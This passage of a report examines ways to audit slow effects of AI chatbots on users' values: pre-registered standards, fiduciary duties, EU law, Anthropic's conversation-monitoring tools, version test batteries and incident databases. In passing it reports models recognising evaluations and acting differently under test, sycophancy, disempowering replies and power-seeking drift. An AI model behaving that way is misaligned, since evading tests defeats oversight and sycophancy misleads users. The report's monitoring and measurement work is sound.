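An auditor can record people's standards before they start using the product. The woman in the table might write that she wants to be able to explain her choices to her family without help, and a year later the auditor would test whether she can. To measure how far her standards have shifted without relying on her memory, the auditor can use anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people that respondents rate at both dates. If the vignette describes someone who weighs three considerations, she would give that person 4 at the start and 7 a year later. The three extra points come from a change in her standard, since the fictional person is the same both times.

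Both methods need a measurement from before the change, so auditors would have to rely on new users. These are mostly young people and late adopters, who may respond differently from other users.

A comparison with people who haven't used the chatbot can show whether it caused the change, but not which group has the better standard.

Somebody has to judge whether users are better off. The auditor could ask a panel to read anonymous accounts of family decisions, some made by users and some by non-users, without knowing which are which. The judges should know what happened afterwards, and should come from different moral and religious traditions so that the result doesn't depend on a single view of family duty. Their standards can also drift, particularly if they use the same chatbots. To check for this, the auditor can include some of last year's accounts in this year's set and see whether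 their scores have changed.

I would put most weight on the recorded standards because they are the only remedy that starts from the user's own view. Auditors would still need the other two remedies to show causation and to catch standards that were poor to begin with.

### When a change of values is an improvement

People may also change their values for good reasons. Perhaps the woman used to think she had to give her brother whatever he asked for, and a year of conversations helped her see she could refuse. She now does worse by the standard she recorded at the start, so an auditor who held people to their old standards would count her moral growth as harm.

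In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a group of researchers from universities and several AI companies, propose that AI should support human flourishing. They warn, however, that a system with a hidden idea of the good life may push users towards it in the name of benevolence, so they want users and communities to decide which goals a system pursues. They distinguish guidance that a person has consented to from goals that others set for her, and they argue that a system can avoid paternalism without satisfying every preference.

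Anderson and colleagues would let users choose among a chatbot that carries out requests, one that thinks problems through with them, and one that challenges them. An auditor could then judge each user's experience against the role they chose for the chatbot. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can still steer that choice.

An auditor can ask users in advance what would count as a good reason for their views or habits to change, since consent at the start doesn't settle whether a later change is welcome. Many would accept being persuaded by an argument but object to losing a habit through disuse. A year later, the auditor could tell each user which way the chatbot tends to lean, show them what they wrote, and ask them to defend their new view against the best objection to it. If the user's earlier criteria and present judgement both support the change, there is little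 cause for concern, but if only their present judgement does, a panel should review the case. This procedure separates persuasion from habituation better than a satisfaction score can, though it can't prove that a change was for the better, and articulate people will find it easier to pass.

### Whether developers have a duty to look

The company holds most of the evidence and has reasons not to examine it closely. Lange argues that failing to examine it is itself a breach of duty. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has undertaken to exercise judgement for someone who depends on that judgement and can't easily protect herself. Lange thinks the developer of an assistant gives this undertaking by designing the assistant to appear to act for the user and inviting her to rely on it. The developer then has four duties: loyalty to her interests, care, good faith in using its power to revise the product,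 and candour about changes.

The duty of care includes a duty to investigate. A user reading her conversations one at a time can hardly notice a drift over months, but the developer could see it in aggregate data. Lange holds that a developer that could find out about the drift but doesn't is in breach, even if nobody could have prevented the harm. He asks for monitoring across the whole user population, alarm thresholds that respond to gradual drift as well as sudden failure, written plans for what happens after an alarm, and outside review. The reviewers should have no commercial ties to the developer. They should see the training data, the monitoring system and the developer's own cost estimates, and be free to publish what they find.

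A duty of this kind has a practical advantage for slow value errors. An auditor can establish within weeks that the developer has no way of noticing whether a chatbot is weakening people's judgement, while proving that it has done so may take years.

Lange's argument is ethical and doesn't make developers fiduciaries in law. Critics of earlier proposals to treat online platforms as fiduciaries objected that the conflict of interest is built into the business, that courts could not enforce the duties at such scale, and that calling platforms fiduciaries might displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting his claim to assistants that people use over long periods and by offering it as an addition to regulation. He also acknowledges that the duty to know gives developers more power over users by requiring closer monitoring. A developer may limit monitoring to protect privacy, but may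 not choose a privacy-protecting design in order to stay ignorant.

The duty of good faith that Lange describes also limits what a company may do with an audit's findings. Suppose an audit shows that the chatbot's ready verdicts are harmful, and the company makes the chatbot challenge everyone. Lange thinks the company exceeds the authority its users gave it if it makes this change only because it believes the change is good for them. He thinks the company should justify the change and consider making it a setting.

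### What European law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) comes closest to a legal welfare audit. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Independent auditors check the companies' compliance, and approved researchers can request data.

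On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, the first time it had applied the Act's strictest tier to an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (National Law Review, 2026, *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*), so no audit of ChatGPT under these rules has taken place. The first companies the Act covered had to comply from August 2023, and their first audit reports came out in late 2024. On the same timetable, an audit of ChatGPT would come out in about spring 2028.

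The audit may also cover only part of ChatGPT. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. When the woman asks about her brother, ChatGPT may answer without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to assess, but regard the question as open.

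Companies have interpreted that term narrowly before. According to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), X published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok, the chatbot built into its platform. Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The Commission is investigating. It is also reviewing the whole Act, including which services it covers, and hopes to finish the review by November 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*, 2026).

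Audits of other services give a mixed picture of what to expect. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that some auditors contradicted their clients. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as very low, while its auditor concluded that the company hadn't shown that its safeguards were effective enough. But many auditors declined to judge areas that regulators were already investigating. KPMG gave no opinion on how TikTok protects minors, and Deloitte left seven risks out of its audit of Shein. Several companies had also changed how they score risks, which makes it hard to compare one year with the next and could completely hide the evidence of a harm that shows up only as a trend.

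The first annual report by the European board that oversees the Act has done little to fill the gap. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of that report, objects that the board summarised what companies and others had already published and declined to assess whether anyone was complying.

Even a thorough audit under the Act would check whether a company had identified and dealt with its risks. Scott and Jahangir note that the reports don't establish whether users are safe, and the reports show even less about whether users are better off.

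### Getting at the data

An auditor who wants to measure effects on people needs to follow the same user across many conversations, know which version of the model she was using, and link both to some measure of how her life is going. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, reports that researchers hardly ever get such data. Some have agreements with AI companies, but these are temporary and usually depend on personal contacts. The researchers have to trust that the data are complete, and they may hesitate to publish results that could lose them their access. They can bypass the company by asking users to donate their conversations, but users who donate may differ from those who don't.

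Vermeulen and Lemoine expect ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act to let vetted researchers request internal data for studying systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaigning group, already uses the same right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

The US drug regulator's Sentinel System lets researchers study sensitive medical records without receiving them. Researchers send in a question and receive only the answer, while hospitals and insurers keep the data. A welfare auditor could similarly ask an AI company for the average regret score of users who asked its model at least ten moral questions in a quarter, separately for each model version. Because the company could return incomplete figures, the auditor could also ask a few hundred users to donate their full histories and check the company's answers against them.

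### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

A company that profits from its chatbot has an interest in how people read the audit results. Suppose the chatbot slightly harms users in all six domains of a flourishing scale, each time by an amount equal to the standard error of the measurement. If the errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one domain will appear to improve, so a company that chooses which result to publicize after seeing them all will usually have an improvement to report without falsifying anything.

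Ruan and colleagues would therefore have the company and the people affected agree on the thresholds beforehand. A product would pass only if its overall effect was positive, no domain fell below its threshold, no group suffered an unacceptable loss, the result held up under other reasonable methods, and no feasible alternative did better. In their hypothetical example, a firm introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, security and meaning in their work, so the firm would have to redesign the system and test it again.

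How the rule treats uncertainty matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a chatbot lowers a welfare score by 0.1 standard deviations, and the audit compares 300 users with 300 non-users. The audit has only about a 23% chance of finding a statistically significant harm. If the rule acts only on significant harm, the company would pass about 77% of the time, and it could improve its chances further by running a smaller study.

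The rule could instead require the company to show that any loss is smaller than, say, 0.05 standard deviations. The study would then need about 6,300 people per group to give a harmless chatbot an 80% chance of passing, and a smaller study would make the company more likely to fail.

An audit that checks many domains in many groups of users will also raise false alarms, so a first failure should lead to a second measurement with new people, and the product should change only if that fails too. The rule should also name who has to act and by when. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub's auditor has rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row, and that the company still refuses to verify ages across its site.

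### How soon an annual audit could give warning

A drift must first grow large enough to detect, and with annual measurements the next audit may then be up to 12 months away. Analysis and outside review might add three months. The table assumes 5,000 people in each group and a comparison group that the chatbot hasn't affected.

| What the auditor measures | Drift per month (standard deviations) | Time to become detectable | Time from start of drift to result |
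|---|---|---|---|
| Moral reasoning without the chatbot | 0.01 | 5.6 months | 9 to 21 months |
| Moral reasoning without the chatbot | 0.002 | 28 months | 31 to 43 months |
| Life satisfaction | 0.001 | 56 months | 59 to 71 months |

Auditing every three months would cut the longest delay in the first row from 21 months to 12. It would make little difference to the last row, where nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the effect to grow.

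Auditors would detect harms sooner when users recognise them. If people regret a decision within a month, and the company surveys them continuously, an auditor could report a rise in regret two to three months after the change that caused it. An annual audit could also show within 15 months that a company had stopped monitoring for gradual harm, since the auditor would not have to wait for any harm to develop.

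## Tracking conversation logs and model versions

An annual audit can come a year after a change in a model becomes detectable. Developers can check sooner by using software to score conversations as they are logged, and by putting the same questions to each new version of the model before release. The logs cover real use, but a shift in them may come from changes in the users, the model, or both. A fixed set of questions isolates changes in the model, but only in how it answers those questions.

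### Watching conversations without reading them

*Clio* (2024) presents the tool that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without employees reading their conversations. It works in five steps:

1. The system draws a random sample of conversations from a chosen period.
2. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out identifying details.
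3. A program groups similar answers into clusters. If a question is multiple-choice, it simply counts the answers.
4. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or users, and a model describes each of the others in a few sentences.
5. A model grades each description from 1 to 5 for privacy, to catch any names or places that slipped through.

Asking the same multiple-choice question about a new sample every week produces a rate that analysts can follow over time.

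*Clio* acknowledges that several safeguards could fail on the same conversation, and that a summary could expose a small community without naming anyone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents a way to extract private information from such a system. But a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from clusters Anthropic was about to publish, and failed, according to Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The company still plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

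A higher minimum cluster size protects users but makes rare harms harder to discover. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a new problem that affects one in 10,000 would appear in about 25. If the minimum were 50, the system would drop the cluster containing them.

The wording of the questions matters too. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to criticise every conversation, it will find something to criticise in all of them, so the clusters will exaggerate how often things go wrong. To monitor the chatbot with the ready verdicts, researchers could ask whether it gave a moral verdict before asking for the user's own view, and allow "not applicable" as an answer, rather than ask how it undermined the user's judgement.

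Organisations that use a chatbot but can't see the developer's logs have less evidence to work with. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, suggest that these organisations look for patterns across many outputs, such as the same line of argument appearing in unrelated tasks, and have people decide what the patterns mean. The proposal is conceptual and, by design, it does not track individuals, so it could not show how any one person changes.

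### The disempowerment study

The most thorough published use of this method to look for slow value errors is *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto. It covers about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for three kinds of disempowerment:

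- Reality distortion: the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms that her neighbours are spying on her.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral judgements over to Claude, such as whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion: she hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, such as what to say when ending a relationship.

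Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rates were 1 in 2,100 for distortion of value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distortion of actions, according to Anthropic figures quoted by The Decoder. Even at these low rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

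In conversations with moderate or severe potential for value judgement distortion, users nearly always asked Claude for a verdict themselves and rarely disputed it. Most often, they wanted Claude to judge someone in their lives. These conversations tended to stay at the same level, while most of those with potential for reality distortion grew more extreme as they went on.

#### Why potential is not harm

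The researchers compare Claude to a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and shapes what she understands about her illness. The doctor could disempower her, but whether he does depends on how he uses that power. Similarly, a user who asks Claude to settle a moral question may get an answer that fits her values perfectly, but a transcript seldom shows what those values are.

The team therefore also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found people acting on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted action in 0.018%, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for her. They found no case of a distorted value judgement. But they could only detect harm that showed in the same conversation, and someone whose values have shifted may never notice the change, let alone return to report it. They regard their figures as a probable lower bound.

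The rating scale is also limited in detecting slow value errors. The conversation with the woman who asks once about lending to her brother, and makes the final decision herself, would probably count as mild or none. A monitor that counted only severe cases would miss a slight bias across millions of such conversations.

### Why the rise in 2025 does not point to a model

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers used conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, which it keeps longer. They sampled more than 500,000 from late 2024 to November 2025, including about 43,000 from each full month listed for 2025, and ran the same classifier on all of them. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs that users were vulnerable also became more common.

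Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 at about that time, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to either model. The rise took several months, whereas a change caused by the release alone should have appeared at once. Users may also have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Better models alone could have raised the share of rated conversations that show disempowerment potential. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 600 are complaints about faulty code and 40 (4%) show disempowerment potential. If a new model halves the coding complaints, only 700 rated conversations remain, and the same 40 make up 5.7% of them. The share has risen by 43% although no more people are at risk.

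The researchers tested part of this explanation by looking within the six subject areas with the highest rates. The rates rose there too, so a shift between subjects can't account for the whole increase. However, the people who rated conversations about relationships in late 2025 may have differed from those who did so a year earlier.

Users gave conversations with disempowerment potential more approval than average, so the team also examined a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, picking the replies it scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering replies were. Training with such a model may not make the problem worse, but it can't be relied on to remove it.

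### How many conversations it takes

Suppose an analyst compares equal samples from two periods, in which the true rates of a harm are *p*₁ and *p*₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each sample needs about

*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

| Starting rate | Conversations per period to detect a doubling | Conversations per period to detect a 10% rise |
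|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,300 | 163,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 1.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 16.5 million |

A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day produces 1.6 million in about 23 minutes, but the analyst should spread the sample over at least a week because people ask different things at night and at weekends. She should also count each user once, or a few heavy users could change the rate. When Anthropic counted each user once in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), its sample shrank from a million conversations to about 639,000.

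Detecting a change in more common behaviour takes far fewer relevant conversations. Users asked for personal guidance in about 38,000 of those 639,000 conversations. If a chatbot gave a verdict before asking for the user's view in half of such conversations, two samples of 38,000 would be enough to detect a change of one percentage point in that share. If the share rose by 0.2 points a month, it would change by that much in five months.

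For a large developer, classifier errors and changes in who is using the model are usually bigger obstacles to detecting drift than random variation.

### When the classifier is wrong

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. A classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the harmless ones. It will flag about 0.19% of all conversations, and slightly more than half of those will be false alarms. If the share of harmful conversations doubles, the flagged rate rises by 47%. If that share stays the same but the classifier flags two harmless conversations in 1,000 instead of one, the flagged rate rises by 53%. An analyst with only the flagged rate couldn't tell which change had occurred, however many conversations she sampled.

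Such a small change in error is hard to rule out. *Who's in Charge?* compared its classifier with a person's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales, 350 ratings in all. The classifier chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is good enough to describe broad patterns, which is all the paper claims. But even after 350 ratings of harmless conversations without a false alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, at 95% confidence, which is nine times the rate of harm in the example. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

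Checking the flagged conversations takes less work. If users have given permission, people can read a random sample of 200, estimate what share were flagged correctly to within about 7 percentage points, and repeat the check every few months. This doesn't reveal what the classifier missed. In the disempowerment study, for example, the small model that did the first screening discarded about 12% of the rated conversations that the full classifier classified as moderate or severe on at least one scale.

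*Clio* says Anthropic plans to keep using its latest models in the tool. Upgrading the classifier this way should reduce errors but could also make the rate jump. The developer can measure the difference by running the old and new classifiers on the same month of conversations. But it may not be able to rescore earlier years, because it will have deleted most of those conversations.

### Separating the model from its users

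A holdout is the surest way to learn whether a new version caused a change. Without one, a developer can compare conversations from just before and just after a release, when most users are the same. Anthropic drew one sample this way in 2026 for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. The comparison works best for sudden changes in behaviour, and a habit that users develop over the following year would not show up.

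Developers can also replay old conversations to a new model. Anthropic used this method to measure the fall in sycophancy between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It took conversations that users had shared as feedback, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It gave the new model the first part of each conversation, presented the earlier replies as the model's own, and graded what the model wrote next. The test is demanding because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already said.

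Replaying a conversation keeps the user's side fixed, so a change in who uses Claude can't affect the result. But some of the original failures will have been bad luck, so even the old model would probably do better on a second attempt. A fair test therefore has to rerun both versions. Anthropic doesn't claim that its new training data caused the improvement, since many things change between one version and the next.

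### Putting the same questions to every version

A developer can rule out the effect of changing users by putting a fixed set of questions to every model version. To test for ready verdicts, the set might contain 30 moral questions, including the one about the loan, each in several wordings. The developer then counts how often each version asks for the user's view before it gives a verdict.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University worked out how precise such a test can be. He wrote 30 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or power than its task needs, and had another model reword each one six ways. He gave all 180 rewordings to two small open models, and a third model classified the replies. He first compared each model with itself and found that two sets of answers typically differed by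 about 3 percentage points, so a gap of that size between two versions may not reflect a real change.

The smallest change that the battery could reliably detect was about 3 points for a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for less consistent models, which gave it 63% to 85% of the time. Detecting changes half as large would take four times as many questions. A better classifier would hardly help, because most of the noise came from the models' own variability.

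Kaplan also found that a single overall score can hide a change. In a preliminary run on seven aspects of behaviour, two shifted clearly while the combined score did not move. A developer should therefore report each value separately.

#### What has changed between versions

Recent comparisons show that models' judgements can change greatly between versions. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) asked successive models to review the same research papers. Told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an accepting score to 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 to 12%. Other instructions changed the figures, but for both Claude and Google's Gemini, the gap between older and newer versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. The Claude comparison used only 24 papers, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Judging papers isn't moral judgement, but a user who relied on the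 model's idea of "good enough" would have had that standard change abruptly with the new version.

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations from each of four families of open models on five trustworthiness benchmarks, covering 36,000 individual decisions. The average change between neighbouring generations was well above what the team would expect if nothing had changed. The result held when they left out any one benchmark or family.

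Research on models' values suggests which way they drift, as well as how far. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5, converged on an increasingly compact set of values, and that developers' alignment methods push those values in different directions. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave many models a questionnaire on which moral concerns matter most, such as care, fairness or loyalty. The models' answers differed from those of a representative sample of people, and more capable models differed more. If that trend continues, each upgrade could move a model's moral advice a little further from what most people think, but a questionnaire can't show whether advice in real conversations changes as much.

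A model can also change while keeping the same name. Kaplan cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that after such a change, an earlier test result no longer describes the model in use, but testers cannot tell this from the result itself. Outside testers therefore need to repeat the test battery on a schedule as well as after each announced release.

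### How small losses add up

Suppose the original version of a chatbot asks for the user's view in 90% of its answers to the test battery, and the company approves any new version that scores no more than 2 percentage points below the last. Ten releases could then lower the score to 70%, even though each one passed its comparison.

Medical researchers call this biocreep. Some drug trials only have to show that a new drug is not worse than the current one by more than a set margin. If the new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, a series of slightly weaker drugs can each pass, and the last may be hardly better than a placebo.

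Comparing every version with the original as well as with its predecessor makes slow drift easier to detect. A test battery with an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference would notice a 2-point loss between neighbouring versions only about one time in nine. If every release lost 2 points, comparing each with the original would give the same battery an 80% chance of detecting the decline by the fourth release. A battery that can detect a 3-point difference would probably detect the decline by the second. With five major updates a year, as GPT-4o had, the second release would come after about 5 months and the fourth after about 10.

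The developer should keep the original model in working order. It should also store every version's answers so that a better classifier can rescore the whole series later. The answers contain no users' data, so there is no privacy reason to delete them.

A fixed baseline can't show that the original model was good. If the original gave verdicts too readily, a new version that did the same would pass. Some departures are also improvements, like the fall in Claude's sycophancy. The company should require a written justification for any large difference from the baseline, in either direction, and keep the old baseline even after approving the change. If it reset the baseline at each approval, gradual drift could start again.

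### Tests that go stale, and tests that models recognise

A battery of test questions becomes less useful as it ages. The questions may end up in training data, the developer may train the model to do well on them, and users' concerns change. The developer can keep most questions secret and replace some each year. As long as the original model can still be run, the developer can test it on the new questions too and keep comparing later models with the baseline.

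A model may also behave differently when a question looks like a test. Kaplan cites an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of one model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. In his own experiment, answers to the questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others, but he doesn't rule out an effect. Replayed conversations with real users are harder to recognise as tests, which is a reason to use them alongside test questions.

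Kaplan took a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers and trained copies of it on medical advice, varying how much of the advice was subtly harmful. He then measured how often the copies sought resources or power they didn't need. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the copy scored only about 1 point worse than one trained on good advice, which is within the noise. When he switched the reasoning off, the same copy scored 30 points worse. Measurements of its internal activity had shown a steady shift all along.

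He induced this drift deliberately in a small model, so it may not resemble what happens in ordinary updates. But operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. A developer that tested a chatbot only with full reasoning could approve a version whose cheaper setting gives noticeably different moral advice. Running the battery in both settings costs little. Developers can also read the model's internal activity, which outsiders usually can't.

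### How soon logs and version tests could give warning

A test of a few hundred questions takes days to run and score, so a developer could detect a change of 3 to 11 points before release. A steady decline of 2 points per release would take 5 to 10 months to detect, as calculated above.

Analysts can detect a large change in the logs almost as quickly. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 1,000 takes 23,500 conversations per period, and a large developer could report it within two to four weeks if it sampled for a week and then checked the classifier. Gradual growth takes longer to detect. If a harm becomes 2% more common each month, it will have risen by 10% after about 5 months, and detecting that rise takes 1.6 million conversations per period. But if changes in the users or the classifier could plausibly move the rate by 25%, as they easily could in the examples above, analysts can't confidently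 attribute the rise to the model for about 11 months.

The disempowerment study was published in January 2026, seven months after the sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not have run it much sooner in that form, because the model they used as a classifier came out only in November. A developer that already had a classifier could have examined each month's conversations at the end of that month. Anthropic's reports on AI and the economy already include monthly figures on how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026), so a monthly series on moral advice would be a small addition.

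Using both methods can also help a developer find a cause faster. If the rate in the logs rises while the battery's scores stay flat, the developer should look first at its users, its classifier and the questions missing from the battery. If both move after the same release, the developer has good reason to suspect the new version and can restore the old one while it investigates.

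## Monitoring society at large

Conversation logs and version tests can show what a chatbot does, but they contain little about what happens after the conversation ends. They can't show whether a user still phones her brother, or whether schools have stopped asking pupils to argue about right and wrong. That evidence has to come from outside the developers, from news reports, online forums, surveys and public records.

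### How drug regulators watch for slow harm

Medicines regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A trial before approval may follow a few thousand patients for some months, which is too few to reveal a rare harm and too short to reveal a slow one. Monitoring therefore continues after a drug goes on sale. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, consider this the closest precedent for tracking how AI affects people at different stages of life. It has four stages:

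1. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects.
2. Analysts search the reports for signals, meaning illnesses that come up unusually often with a particular drug.
3. Researchers check each signal against medical records or in a new trial.
4. If the harm is real, the regulator or manufacturer adds a warning, restricts the drug or withdraws it.

A standard tool for finding signals is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose *a* reports about a drug mention liver failure and *b* don't, while *c* reports about all other drugs mention it and *d* don't. The ratio is

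PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]

If liver failure is mentioned in 3% of reports about a painkiller (60 of 2,000) and 1% of reports about other drugs (5,000 of 500,000), the ratio is 3. Analysts commonly investigate if the ratio is at least 2, the difference is statistically significant and there are at least three cases. They don't need to know how many people take the drug, because they compare reports only with other reports.

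The method works best for unusual illnesses. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who sees one may not suspect a painkiller. This was a problem with rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, which American regulators approved in May 1999. In November 2000, a published trial showed more heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. But the trial had no placebo group, so the manufacturer, Merck, could argue that naproxen had protected the heart. Regulators added a warning in April 2002. In September 2004, nearly four years after the first trial was published, a trial with a placebo group found that rofecoxib roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September.

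Researchers studying rofecoxib also had three advantages over researchers studying AI. The drug came in fixed doses, whereas a "dose" of chatbot use could be a message, an hour or a decision, and the product changes several times a year. Prescription records showed who had taken the drug and when, but only the developer knows who used which version of a chatbot. Doctors also had a standard way to diagnose a heart attack, and no such standard exists for identifying someone who no longer asks what they owe a brother. The reporting ratio would also fail to detect a fault that all chatbots share. If every chatbot gave verdicts too readily, reports about one would look like reports about the rest, and the ratio would stay near 1.

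### Incident databases

Incident databases are the nearest thing AI has to a collection of side-effect reports. The OECD's monitor uses language models to find and label incidents in the international news, while the non-profit AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports. The OECD's monitor lists over 17,000 incidents and the AI Incident Database has over 1,600 reports (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *Move Fast and Mend Things*). An entry can appear within days of a news story, but there may be no story until a family sues or a journalist investigates.

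Automatic labelling can be inconsistent. In July 2026 ChatGPT had two global outages within a week. The OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) lists the earlier one as meeting the monitor's definition because it disrupted a service that many people relied on. The OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) lists the later one as having caused no harm under the monitor's framework. If such labelling decisions shift over time, the monthly count will change even if nothing else does.

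Databases built from news also favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over chronic and diffuse ones, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Few newspapers would report, for example, that a woman refused her brother a loan after a chatbot advised against it.

Laws that require companies to report incidents fill little of this gap. The EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. But Mengesha and colleagues note that its definition of "serious" excludes many harms that most people would consider serious, and that authorities don't have to publish the reports. California's law covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control.

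### Why counts mislead without exposure

Incident counts are rising quickly. Williams and Scurrell cite annual totals of 149, 233 and 362 for 2023 to 2025. A count, however, is the product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × harm per use × share of harms reported

Exposure is how much people use the system. If exposure triples and the other two stay the same, the count triples even though the system is no more dangerous.

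Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods. Analysts start with a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and the time span. For each quantity, they use direct measurements if these exist, combine partial sources if they don't, and ask experts as a last resort. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analysts give no estimate.

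In their main case study, exposure is the number of conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Harm is the number in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The estimate takes three steps:

1. From ChatGPT's published user numbers and its share of web traffic, the team estimated that weekly chatbot users in the US rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
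2. OpenAI had reported signs of suicidal planning or intent in the conversations of about 0.15% of its weekly users. The team applied this percentage to all chatbots.
3. It used OpenAI's test results to estimate the share of undesired responses, at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The last column below adds an invented third year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Invented third year |
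|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 | 11 million |
| Conversations with an undesired response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 | 3.3 million |
| Harm per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 | 0.30 |

Harm rose by two-thirds while the risk per conversation nearly halved, a pattern Mengesha and colleagues call "mitigating". "Escalating" means that both exposure and risk rose, "concentrating" that fewer people face a greater risk, and "receding" that neither figure is getting worse. The invented third year would count as receding, yet it has 3.3 million harmful conversations, more than in 2024. A regulator also needs the totals, because the categories describe only the direction of change.

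These estimates are rough. The team's calculation gives a 58.6% chance that the pattern is mitigating, 9.8% that it is escalating and 31.6% that the data are inconclusive. OpenAI's test used challenging conversations, so applying its results to all conversations probably overstates the harm. The fall in risk also depends on OpenAI's figures applying to its rivals, whose combined share of use had grown to about 40%.

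Yearly totals can also hide a rise and fall within the year. On the team's assumptions, there were about 130,000 undesired responses in January 2024. If use grew steadily during 2025, there were about 650,000 in July 2025 and about 130,000 again in December. A reader comparing the two yearly totals would learn that harm had grown, but not that it had peaked and fallen back to its starting level while the number of users grew sevenfold.

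The databases recorded almost none of this. The team found 2 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD's monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the team removed duplicates and general reports. Entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold while estimated harm rose 1.7 times, which would mean that harm had become 3.6 times as likely to be reported. The counts are too small for that figure to be reliable, but much of a rise in entries may come from press attention.

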